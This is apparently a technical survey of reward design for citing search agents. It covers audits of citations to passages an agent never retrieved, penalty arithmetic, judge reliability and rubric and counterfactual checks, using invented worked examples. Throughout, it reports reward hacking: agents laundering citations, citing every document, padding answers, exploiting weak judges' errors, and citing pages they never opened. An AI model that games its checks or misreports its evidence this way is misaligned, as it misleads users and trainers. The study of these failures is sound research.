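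| Reward | Searches deleted | Invented identifier | Laundering, label-free | Laundering, worst case | Mean change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 0 | 0 | 4.30 | 6.66 | −0.489 |
| R₀ with L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.689 |
| R₀ with U, L and F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.689 |
| Full bundle of penalties | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 3.37 | −2.132 |

The zeros come from a finite sample, so Liu and colleagues give an upper bound on the true rate. If n independent questions produce no successes, the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is 0.50% for 593 questions.

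R₀ already penalizes deleting searches, though perhaps only by a small margin. Deletion triggers two flags, one for too little searching and one for citing passages the agent did not retrieve, which together lower the reward by about 0.157. If t counts searches individually, deleting four would reduce the tool penalty by 0.16, slightly more than the flags subtract. Deletion did not raise the reward in any logged rollout, but it might in some if the tool penalty were slightly higher.

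A laundering edit lowers the reward by about half a point on average under R₀, far more than the 0.079 for the flag. Most of the loss presumably comes from grounding, because a passage chosen for its wording usually supports the answer less well than the one the agent cited. In the worst case, laundering succeeds on 6.66% of questions, or about one in 15. This rate reflects how the scoring works, not how often the agent launders its citations.

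Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations of U, L and F to find which penalties matter. The worst-case rate was about 6.7% in every combination without L and zero in the rest, so adding L alone was enough to close the gap in this sample. Laundering still succeeded in 4.0% of cases when L had a quarter of its full weight of 1.2, and in 3.2% at half weight. The full weight stopped it, and doubling that weight changed only the margin.

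The 6.66% rate depends on the strength of the attack. When the program ranked passages with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and the worst-case attacker could choose among 16 candidates, the rate under R₀ reached 13.74%. With the L penalty it stayed at zero. Liu and colleagues also ran the audit on logged HotpotQA rollouts from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. Across 3,829 usable rollouts, the worst-case rate under R₀ ranged from 10.57% to 19.60% by model. With L it was zero for all four models, and with the full bundle it was between 4.70% and 8.44%. The gap in R₀ thus appears across agents that differ a good deal in skill, but all four replications use the same question set.

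### Scoring rollout C

To score the invented rollouts, we assume that each one has a right answer, meets the format constraints, makes two searches and has no invalid actions. We omit the length term because it is about the same for all of them. Rollouts A and B get full marks for grounding, and each earns 1.15 + 1.05 + 0.30 − 0.08 = 2.42.

Suppose P9, which rollout C cites without having retrieved it, does give Marlow's birthplace, so C gets full marks for grounding. C then loses only the 0.079 for its flag and earns 2.34. Rollout D makes the same searches and gives the same answer, and cites P4, which its search returned but which never mentions Kelby. D gets nothing for grounding and is flagged for citing the wrong support.

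| Rollout | R₀ | R₀ with L |
|---|---|---|
| A: read P2 and P7, then answered | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| B: remembered, then confirmed | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| C: cited P9, never retrieved | 2.34 | 1.14 |
| D: cited P4, retrieved but irrelevant | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Before the repair, C beats D by 1.05 points, so an agent that failed to find good evidence would score much higher by citing a plausible passage from elsewhere in the collection than by citing what it had retrieved. After the repair, C loses to D by only 0.15 points, and would still win if the L penalty were half as large. B scores the same under both rewards.

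C's citation leads the reader to a passage that supports the answer and D's does not, so one could argue that C deserves the higher reward. But the agent never saw P9 and had no basis for believing that it supports anything. An agent that cites unseen passages must be guessing or remembering their identifiers. It may be remembering them if they are public and stable, as Wikipedia titles are. If it is guessing, rewarding the lucky guesses also produces unlucky ones, which nobody checks after deployment. A designer who cares only about whether the reader finds support could reasonably accept such citations and rely on a support check, but one who wants citations to record what the agent read could not.

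### Why more penalties can protect less

The full bundle in Liu and colleagues' table combines U, L and F with four more penalties, for answering without citations, repeating a query, searching too much, and citing a passage that the annotators did not mark as support. Laundering edits lose more reward on average under this bundle than under any other version, but 3.37% of them succeed, whereas none succeed under the L penalty alone.

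Rollouts C and D show how this happens. The 0.8 penalty for citing unmarked passages lowers D's score from 1.29 to 0.49. C cites a good passage and, assuming the annotators marked it, stays at 1.14, so laundering again earns the higher score.

Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a logged MuSiQue rollout. The laundering edit changed one citation and left the answer and the searches unchanged. They call the change in reward from an edit its margin, so a positive margin means that the edit raises the reward.

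1. Under R₀ the margin was +0.81375. This is exactly 1.05 × 0.775, which is what one would get if the grounding score rose by 0.775 while the flag for the unretrieved passage switched on and the flag for the wrong support switched off.
2. The L penalty subtracts 1.2, which makes the margin −0.38625. The edit no longer pays.
3. The original rollout was already paying the 0.8 penalty for an unmarked passage, and the edit removes it. The margin rises to +0.41375, and the edit pays again.

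In general, if a designer adds a set S of penalties to R₀, the margin becomes

M_S = M₀ − Σ λⱼ · (fⱼ(edited) − fⱼ(original))

where M₀ is the margin under R₀, λⱼ is the weight of penalty j, and fⱼ is 1 if its detector fires and 0 if it does not. When an edit sets off a detector, the bracket is +1 and the margin falls by λⱼ. When an edit switches a detector off, the bracket is −1 and the margin rises by the same amount, as if the agent had received a refund.

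Adding a penalty never hurts if no edit in the set switches the new detector off. Every bracket is then zero or positive, so no margin can rise and no new edit can succeed. A flawless original rollout always meets this condition because no detector fires on it. If some edits do switch a detector off, a rejected edit succeeds again whenever it reduces the penalty by at least as much as its shortfall. In the saved case, the edit reduced the penalty by 0.8, and its shortfall had been 0.38625.

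The rest of the sample fits this account. Under the full bundle, worst-case laundering succeeded 13.92% of the time among rollouts that already carried the 0.8 penalty, compared with 0.22% among the others. Agents produce many imperfect rollouts early in training, so a reward audited only on clean examples could look much safer than it is.

The bundle also penalised rollouts that broke none of the basic rules. Liu and colleagues selected 593 questions whose logged rollouts had searched one to five times, cited only retrieved passages and not repeated themselves. The L penalty applied to none of these rollouts, but the full bundle penalised about a quarter of them, mainly because it treats the annotators' list of supporting passages as complete. An agent that finds its fact in a passage the annotators didn't mark loses 0.8.

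### Other ways to enforce the rule

A penalty works only if it outweighs the most an agent could gain by breaking the rule. In the audited sample, the largest gain from laundering under R₀ was 0.81375, so a weight of 1.2 was enough. With the full bundle, the weight on L would have to exceed 1.61 just to stop the saved case. Liu and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only one finite set of edits, and that a different set or a cleverer attacker could produce a larger gain.

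Designers can avoid the arithmetic by ranking rollouts first by whether L fired, then by the rest of the reward. Gains on other reward terms then cannot offset a laundered citation. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the saved candidates, it selected no laundered citations, the same result as the additive penalty. Standard GRPO needs a single score per rollout, however, so a designer would have to convert the ranking back into scores before using it in training.

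A stricter approach lets the agent cite only what it has retrieved. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a passage of scientific text should cite. The model has up to five actions to search, inspect papers and select one it has already retrieved. Because it cannot name any other paper, laundering and invention cannot occur, and the reward needs no term for them. This suits a task that outputs a single citation, but a long report with free-form citations would need an interface that checks each one as the agent writes it.

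All of these checks depend on the program knowing what the tools returned, but the reward code may not receive that information. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that in veRL, a widely used training library, the reward function often gets only the model's output text and the reference answer. The programmer then has to recover the retrieved passages by looking for the markers around tool results in the text. This weakens the guarantee that the agent cannot edit the log, because if the agent learned to write such a marker followed by a made-up passage, a carelessly written parser would treat the passage as a search result. It is safer to build the list of retrieved passages from the training program's own record of which text came from the tools, which it already needs in order to exclude that text from the update.

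That record is useful for more than checking citations. *STAMP* (2026) traces each cited document that supports the answer back to the action that first retrieved it, and gives that action extra credit in training. On three sets of hard web-search questions, agents trained this way scored 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points higher than agents trained with ordinary GRPO under the same conditions.

### What counts as retrieved

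The HERALD experiments used fixed collections of short passages, so whenever the tool returned a passage, the agent had its full text. On the live web, a search tool usually returns a list of pages with a title, an address and a few lines of text for each. The agent can open a page to read the rest, or cite it based on those few lines alone.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often current systems open the pages they cite. On 65 research questions, GPT-5.6 Luna cited 496 pages and opened 95 of them, or 19%. The snippets it worked from had a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 cited pages, about 2%. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because Sonnet 5's search tool returns encrypted page content and the researchers could not see how much of each page the model received. QUEST, an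 open research agent, opened 74% of its cited pages, but a separate model read them and passed on only an extract.

Nearly all of these citations could pass proof of retrieval if the check accepts a page that appeared in the search results. Ma and colleagues' protocol accepts them too, since its web search tool assigns an identifier to each page and returns a short snippet with it. A stricter check would require the agent to have opened the page. That would be just as easy to run, but it would fail agents that found what they needed in the snippet, and it would reward opening pages whether or not the agent read them.

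Giving the agent the full text of the cited documents seems to help. When Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports with those documents in the input, the claims overstated the evidence slightly less often. When the researchers also told the models to keep each conclusion within what the sources established, the share of claims that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Instructions without the documents had much less effect. The models presumably missed some qualifications because they had never seen them.

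### Retrieval, support and use

Retrieving a passage does not prove that it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues also report their zeros only for the rollouts, edits and collections they tested. The audit did not cover free-form citations, paraphrases, the live web, or attackers that use a language model to choose the passage. It concerns how a reward scores rollouts. An agent trained on the repaired reward is a separate matter, since it triggered L in only 18 of 58,368 training rollouts.

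An agent can also pass a retrieval check by citing every document it received, since all of them are in the log. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this citation hacking. In that paper, a judge scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed for the answer. On that score alone, an agent could get full marks by citing everything, so the judge also subtracts points for irrelevant citations.

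Real, relevant sources often don't support the claims they are cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) checked the citations in reports that 14 models wrote with web search. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked, and a judge found that at least 80% of the cited pages were on the claim's topic. But the judge found the claim's specific facts in the cited page for only 39% to 77% of claims, depending on the model.

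Even when an agent retrieved a passage that supports its claim, it may not have used that passage to reach its answer. *TRACER* (2026), which studies agents that work with both images and text, lists failures in which an agent cites a retrieved snippet but relies on an earlier description of a picture. In some of its examples, the citation stays the same when the cited evidence is removed. Rollout B is the same kind of case.

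## Checking that a cited passage supports the claim

Unlike a retrieval check, a support check uses the text of the cited passages. Some rewards use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. Others measure how much the agent's citations overlap with a list of supporting passages that annotators marked in advance for each question. Many recent rewards use a judge that marks each criterion in a written rubric as met or not met.

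### Entailment models, citation recall and citation precision

Researchers rewarded models for supported citations before today's search agents existed. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 system by Menick and colleagues, who trained a separate model to predict whether a quoted passage supports a claim and used its yes-or-no predictions as the reward. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, scored each sentence and each citation separately. Their model did not search, but received a question and five retrieved passages and wrote an answer with citations in brackets.

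Two measures come from ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers. Citation recall is the share of sentences in the answer that their cited passages support. If a sentence cites several passages, an entailment model checks the sentence against all of them together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence, so it falls when the model adds irrelevant ones.

Suppose a model writes four sentences about the Varrow Bridge:

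| Sentence | Cites | Cited text implies it? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith Marlow designed the Varrow Bridge. | P2 | yes | P2 |
| She was born in Kelby. | P7, P5 | yes | P7 |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | P2, P5 | no | none |
| Kelby is a fishing port. | nothing | no | none |

Two of the four sentences have support, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the five citations help, so citation precision is 40%.

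Huang and colleagues turned these measures into a reward by adding 0.2 for each sentence or citation that passes and subtracting 0.2 for each that fails. They did the same for each key fact the answer should contain. If Kelby is the only key fact here, the answer gets 0.2 for including it, 0 for its sentences and −0.2 for its citations, for a total of 0. Dropping the last two sentences and the stray citation of P5 would raise the total to 1.

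Each additional sentence with one supporting citation adds 0.4, the same amount a model gains by including the key fact rather than leaving it out. The reward therefore gives a model some reason to pad its answer with sentences that are easy to support. Using the percentages as the reward would remove that incentive, but a model could then score 100% by writing one safe sentence.

Huang and colleagues assigned the score for each sentence to its last token and the score for each citation to its closing bracket. On almost every measure, this worked better than giving the whole reward at the end of the answer. They also tried rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidates and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example. This generally helped more than reinforcement learning, and combining the two worked best. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model had learned from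 examples written by an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, and it beat that version by an average of 4.0%, 0.9% and 10.6% on three question sets.

However, the rewards were the benchmark's own evaluation functions, so if the trained model had learned quirks of the entailment model, its test scores would have risen too. Entailment models are also meant to take full sentences, which is probably why the one Xu and colleagues tried did badly with bare answers.

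### Overlap with annotated passages

A program can avoid reading the passages at all if annotators have already done so. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, used this approach to train agents with three billion parameters to check claims. The agent may search up to three times. It then gives a verdict (support, refute or not enough information) and lists the identifiers of the passages it relies on. The evidence score compares that list with the gold passages, meaning those the annotators marked:

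evidence score = (passages in both lists) / (passages in either list)

If the gold passages are P2 and P7, an agent that cites exactly those two passages scores 1. Citing P2, P7 and P5 scores 2/3, and citing only P2 scores 1/2, so the agent loses reward both for omitting gold passages and for citing irrelevant ones.

A right verdict earns 2 points and a valid format earns 1. If the rewards were simply added, an agent that guessed the right verdict and cited nothing useful would earn 3 of a possible 4 points. He and colleagues therefore multiply the reward for the verdict by a validity weight. The weight is 1 if the agent cited every gold passage, 0.5 if it cited more than half of them, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the resulting rewards for a claim with two gold passages.

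| Verdict | Gold passages cited | Evidence score | Total without the weight | Total with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | one | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | none | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | both | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the weight, a wrong verdict with all the evidence earns more than a right verdict with half of it. A claim that needs two passages can never get the half credit, because one passage is exactly half the evidence and the rule requires more than half. The weight does not apply when the correct verdict is "not enough information", since such claims often have no complete set of passages to find.

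He and colleagues trained versions without each component. Without the evidence score, the agent's citations improved for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Without the validity weight, the share of responses that cited every gold passage fell sharply after about 60 steps in one of their two models, although the reward still included the evidence score. He and colleagues infer that this model had found a shortcut to the right verdict. The share recovered gradually but stayed below that of the version with the weight. This fits the table, where citing the second passage adds only 0.5 to the reward for a right verdict without the weight and 2.5 with it.

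The program can compute this overlap exactly, but the result depends on the annotators' list. As in Liu and colleagues' audit, an agent can lose reward for citing a good passage that the annotators missed. To reduce this problem, He and colleagues kept only claims for which GPT-4o, given the evidence, reproduced both the annotated verdict and the annotated passages, which left about 70% of the data. That removed many ambiguous claims, which an agent will still meet in practice. Nobody has marked the gold passages for an arbitrary question on the open web, so this reward is mostly limited to prepared datasets.

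### A rubric for every hop: CaRR

*Chaining the Evidence* introduces Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) for questions with many linked clues. One of its training questions asks which body took over a scenic riverside road in the early 1970s. The clues lead from a charity that raises money for three health organisations to the city where one of them took over a former college, then to that city's bus station, and finally to the road. An agent trained on outcome rewards gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, after identifying only a highway and the road. In its reasoning, it considered Ottawa as the city, but the correct city was Kingston, Ontario. The agent cited a page for each factual sentence in its short explanation, so it could have received full marks if only those sentences were checked.

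CaRR compares the agent's response with everything the question implies. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop statements, with a placeholder for each name that the agent has to find. For the Varrow Bridge question there would be two:

- R1: ‹E1› designed the Varrow Bridge.
- R2: ‹E1› was born in ‹E0›, where ‹E0› is the answer.

The paper's questions are much longer, averaging 10.1 statements in one test subset. The statements serve as the rubric and stay fixed during training. A judge model scores each rollout in three steps.

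1. The judge reads the final response and extracts the name it gives for each placeholder. If the response does not state a name explicitly, every statement that contains that placeholder fails. The name need not match a reference.
2. The program collects the text that the rollout contains from each cited page, including search snippets, opened pages and keyword matches. The judge decides whether this text supports each statement with the agent's names filled in.
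3. The program keeps only the supported statements that connect to the answer through shared names.

The rubric reward is the number of statements that survive all three steps, divided by the total number.

The second step includes a form of proof of retrieval, since a page the agent never received contributes no text. The program also reads at most 20 cited pages, which stops the agent from citing everything. However, the judge checks each statement against the combined text of all the cited pages, so an agent that attached the right pages to the wrong sentences would not be penalized.

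The third step prevents the agent from getting credit for statements that are easy to satisfy. In an example from the paper's prompt, a question about a political movement includes the statement that ‹E1› is a rural settlement in an Asian province, which is true of thousands of villages. The statement counts only if other supported statements link the village to an activist born there, the activist to her movement, the movement to its propaganda institution, and the institution to the unit that is the answer. When the researchers removed this step for a four-billion-parameter model, they saw agents learn to satisfy isolated statements with irrelevant names. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

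### Mixing the rubric with the outcome

The training method, Citation-aware GRPO (C-GRPO), gives rubric credit only to rollouts with a right answer:

R = (1 − α) · outcome + α · outcome · (rubric reward / highest rubric reward in the group)

The outcome is 1 or 0, and the researchers set α to 0.3. A wrong answer therefore earns 0 no matter how well the agent cited its sources, and a right answer earns between 0.7 and 1.

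Suppose three of eight rollouts are right, with rubric rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.8 is the highest in the group. C-GRPO gives them rewards of 1, 0.85 and 0.775. Normalizing across all eight rollouts, including the five failures, gives them advantages of about +1.57, +1.22 and +1.05. Plain GRPO would have given each of them +1.29. The update therefore still reinforces the shortcut rollout, about two-thirds as strongly as the thorough one. If all eight rollouts are right, only the rubric separates them. With four rollouts at 1 and four at 0.775, the thorough ones get +1 and the shortcuts get −1. C-GRPO therefore discourages shortcuts most on questions that the agent usually gets right.

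Dividing by the highest rubric reward in the group also makes the standard relative. If the best rollout satisfied only one statement in ten and had the right answer, it would still earn the full reward.

The researchers also tried giving rubric credit to wrong answers, but BrowseComp accuracy fell to 13.3%, below the 14.7% from the outcome reward alone. They explain that in a group with few right answers, a wrong rollout with a decent rubric score can get a reward above the group mean, so the update reinforces it.

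The researchers checked the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, by reviewing its decisions on ten rollouts. It was right on 97.7% of 128 names and 95.1% of 164 support decisions. All ten rollouts came from an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the check does not cover an agent that has had thousands of chances during training to find the judge's mistakes. The method also needs questions built from linked facts, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not carry over directly to training on open-ended questions, where some requirements are unstated.

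### VERITAS: from the passage to the reasoning

CaRR scores what the agent tells the user at the end. Xu and colleagues designed VERITAS to score the reasoning on the way there. They applied it to Search-R1, which writes no citations, so the text that needs support is the agent's own reasoning, and the evidence is whatever the last search returned. Their reward is a weighted sum:

R = 1.0 · (exactly right answer) + 0.05 · (information-think) + 0.02 · (think-answer)

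The last two terms check whether the reasoning after a search uses the results and whether the last block of reasoning contains the answer. Both measures come from Xu and colleagues' diagnosis of existing agents. The researchers left out think-search faithfulness, on which those agents already did well. They deliberately kept the weights small, and accuracy fell when they raised either above 0.05.

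Xu and colleagues trained a small judge to imitate a large one, because calling the large one at every training step would have cost too much. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 samples from Search-R1 rollouts and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of them. The small model agreed with Claude on 89.9% of the remaining 3,000. One author also labelled 100 examples by hand. The small model matched 91 of these labels and Claude matched 85, which suggests that the small model lost little accuracy by imitating Claude, although 100 examples are too few to rank the two.

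The think-answer term uses the text match from the diagnosis, so it requires no model and almost no compute. However, it fails an agent that paraphrases, and it would pass reasoning that mentions the answer only as one of several guesses.

When Xu and colleagues applied the information-think reward from the first training step, the agent scored 76.6% on that measure, averaged over the seven question sets. When they trained on answers alone for one epoch (a full pass through the training questions) and then phased the reward in, it scored 69.7%. But exactly right answers were less common with the early reward, at 43.3% compared with 44.7%. Xu and colleagues describe this as the agent learning to hack the faithfulness reward. They may be right, but they measured the trained agents with the same small model that had supplied the reward. The extra seven points could mean that the agent used the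 passages more or that it learned the phrasing the small model accepts, and only a separate judge could distinguish the two.

### How reliable the judges are

Leung and colleagues tested eight off-the-shelf models as citation judges on a long report covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. They had tampered with about 60% of the report's cited claims. In one case, the report called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as infinite, so it does not support the claim.

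The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. For each pair, the judges decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Leung and colleagues had six models vote on the reference labels. A person then reviewed every decision and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. Only 115 pairs (18.4%) counted as supported. Tampering can't explain all the failures, since it affected about 60% of the claims but more than 80% of the pairs failed.

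The table gives each judge's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. Costs are relative to the cheapest judge.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1 on relevance | F1 on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
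| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that a reward designer does not need the most expensive judge. On relevance, one of the cheapest judges did best. On support, the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap, so the ranking in the last column could be noise. The test had only 115 supported pairs, all in a single document, so it could also have missed a real difference.

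Judges with similar F1 scores can make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18.3% of the supported citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. Combining these rates with the F1 scores gives the approximate counts:

| Judge | Supported citations rejected (of 115) | Unsupported citations accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 12 |

Leung and colleagues say the judges' main error when checking support is rejecting good citations. Their reason is that the judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the tampered claims, depending on the type of tampering. Rejecting good citations is the main error for GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted three unsupported citations for every good one it rejected. An agent trained against a judge like GPT-OSS-120B may learn to cite less or to hedge, since good citations often go unrewarded. With a judge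 like GPT-5.4-mini, it can earn reward for citations that only look right.

The choice of judge also affects measurements of deployed systems, so a support rate is hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. Onweller and colleagues found support for only 47.7% of the claims for which GPT-5.4 gave a citation. The true figure would be about 50% if their judge had made errors at GPT-5.4-mini's rates, and about 90% if it had made them at GPT-OSS-120B's rates. Those error rates come from a document full of traps and will not carry over exactly, and Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

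A scorer also has to determine which claims a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues' program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but if the citation applies only to the last sentence, the program counts the earlier ones as failures.

Comparisons made with a single judge are safer. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150 and scored every report the same way. The share of claims with support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble combining so much material. A reward based only on whether a cited page is on topic would not have captured the decline.

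### What happens when a model trains against a judge

Leung and colleagues' judges marked a fixed document. During training, the model being judged changes in response to the marks, and whatever the judge wrongly accepts becomes more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on medical and scientific questions. The task did not involve citations, but as with a citation rubric, a judge marked each criterion as met or not met.

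Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and in separate runs against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the stronger judge agreed on about 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met all three panel members rejected.

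| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited improvements were ones that all three panel members rejected. The true rates of wrong credit are probably higher, since a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if all three rejected it. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

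Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that satisfied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a response that was merely on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. All of them have close equivalents in citation checking. A page may support only the first half of a sentence, a judge may fill in a step the page leaves out, or a page may be about the right person but not contain the fact. CaRR's single-hop statements reduce the first problem because they have fewer parts to overlook, and its rule about explicit names addresses part of the second.

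GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in this experiment, yet it had the lowest F1 on support in Leung and colleagues' test. Designers should therefore test a judge on the task it will score. Even then, a static test does not show how reliable the judge will be during training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit a kind of judging mistake that was rare in the test.

A stronger judge does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. When a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric still preferred it to the original, but equally capable judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete according to the rubric, but less concise and less factually correct. A citation reward that counts supported claims without considering whether they answer the question has the same weakness.

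### The remembered answer under each scorer

Suppose rollouts A, B, C and D each end with the same two sentences. The first names Marlow as the designer of the bridge and cites P2. The second gives Kelby as her birthplace and cites P7 in rollouts A and B, P9 in C, and P4 in D. As before, P9 does give her birthplace but C never retrieved it, and P4 does not mention Kelby. With a perfect entailment model and a perfect judge, the scores are:

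| Rollout | Citation recall | Evidence score | CaRR rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, then answered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: remembered, then confirmed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: cited a page it never retrieved | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D: cited an irrelevant page | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

In C and D, CaRR gives no reward even for the supported statement about the designer, because the statement that links Marlow to Kelby failed.

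Rollout B gets full marks in every column. It would probably score as well under VERITAS, since its reasoning mentions both P7 and Kelby. More accurate judges would not change this, because B's claims do have support. A and B differ in what the agent would have written if P7 had named another town, and none of these scorers tests this by rerunning the agent with a different P7.

For a reader who wants one checkable fact, B is as good as A. The difference matters more when one passage can't settle the claim. Suppose an agent writes that no study has linked a drug to liver damage, and cites a review that found no such link. The review supports the sentence. But whether a doctor should rely on it depends on whether the agent also considered the newer studies in its search results. A support scorer reads only the cited passages.

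The kinds of mistakes a judge makes also matter. An agent that takes a claim from a passage will usually write something close to what the passage says. An agent that starts from memory may find a passage that nearly agrees, such as a page about the right event with a different year. Small mismatches like this are harder for judges to detect. In Leung and colleagues' test, judges most often missed subtle tampering, such as crediting the wrong person or mixing true and false details, and they accepted about one in seven of those claims.

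In training, C-GRPO would give no reward to an outdated answer, such as the former mayor's name, because it doesn't match the reference answer. A deployed agent has no reference answer, and a support check alone would accept the outdated answer because the old page supports it.

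## Changing the evidence to see whether the agent reacts

A support check cannot distinguish rollouts A and B because it uses only a single transcript. To distinguish them, someone has to change P7 and compare the agent's behavior before and after, which researchers call a counterfactual test. Wallat and colleagues ran such tests by planting words, and Ma and colleagues did so by replacing tool results with the word "content", but both were diagnosing models after training. A training reward has to repeat the comparison for thousands of rollouts, so each comparison must take little compute.

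The most direct method is to go back to the point where the agent received the passage, swap the passage for another, and let the agent finish the task again. We can learn little from one rerun because the agent's choices are partly random. But if the agent has five steps left, running each version of the passage four times would add 40 model turns to a single rollout. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) studies such comparisons for individual decisions, particularly how to train when only some of the alternative outcomes are available.

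Another method takes less computation because the model does not have to write anything new. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it has already written, so a program can keep the text fixed, alter the evidence that precedes it, and measure how much less likely the text becomes.

### Removing the cited sentences: SelfCite

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to citations in answers about long documents. A program splits the document into numbered sentences. The model then answers a question one statement at a time, listing the numbers of the sentences it cites after each statement.

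Let r be a statement, C the whole document and E the sentences that the model cited for r. Chuang and colleagues define two measures:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

Here p(r | C) is the probability that the model would write r with the whole document in its input. The question and the earlier statements stay in the input throughout. A large drop means that the cited sentences were necessary, because the model would probably not have written the statement without them. A hold near or above zero means that they were sufficient, because the model would still have written it with nothing else to read. The reward is the sum of the two. Since log p(r | C) appears once with each sign, it cancels:

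reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

The program therefore needs only two probabilities for each candidate citation.

In an invented example, a document has three sentences, one each from P2, P5 and P7, and the statement is "She was born in Kelby." With the whole document in the input, the statement's log-probability is −2.0, a probability of about 13.5%. The table gives the example's values for four possible citations.

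| Cited | Log p without the cited text | Log p with the cited text alone | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P7 | −9.0 | −2.4 | 7.0 | −0.4 | 6.6 |
| P5 | −2.1 | −8.8 | 0.1 | −6.8 | −6.7 |
| P7 and P5 | −9.1 | −2.2 | 7.1 | −0.2 | 6.9 |
| P2, P5 and P7 | −9.2 | −2.0 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |

The reward separates P7, which gives the birthplace, from P5, which does not. But it is highest when the model cites the whole document, because the hold is then exactly zero and the drop is the full difference between having the document and having nothing. A model could therefore raise its reward by citing more, and Chuang and colleagues had to guard against this.

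### What the SelfCite reward gained

Chuang and colleagues used the reward to choose among sampled citations, not for reinforcement learning. They started with LongCite-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already fine-tuned to cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten lists of citations and removed duplicates, which left about five on average. They discarded any list that covered more than 384 tokens, unless it cited a single sentence, then scored the rest and kept the best one. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, changes the citations but not the statements.

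Sampling and scoring take time with every answer, so the researchers also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. For each of about 2,000 questions, they paired two responses that had the same statements, one with the model's original citations and the other with the best-of-N citations. They then used SimPO, a preference-training method, to make the model more likely to produce the best-of-N citations.

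They tested each version on LongBench-Cite, which has five sets of tasks on long texts. GPT-4o judged citation recall and precision, and F1 combines the two.

| Version | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With best-of-N sampling | 77.5 | 93.4 |
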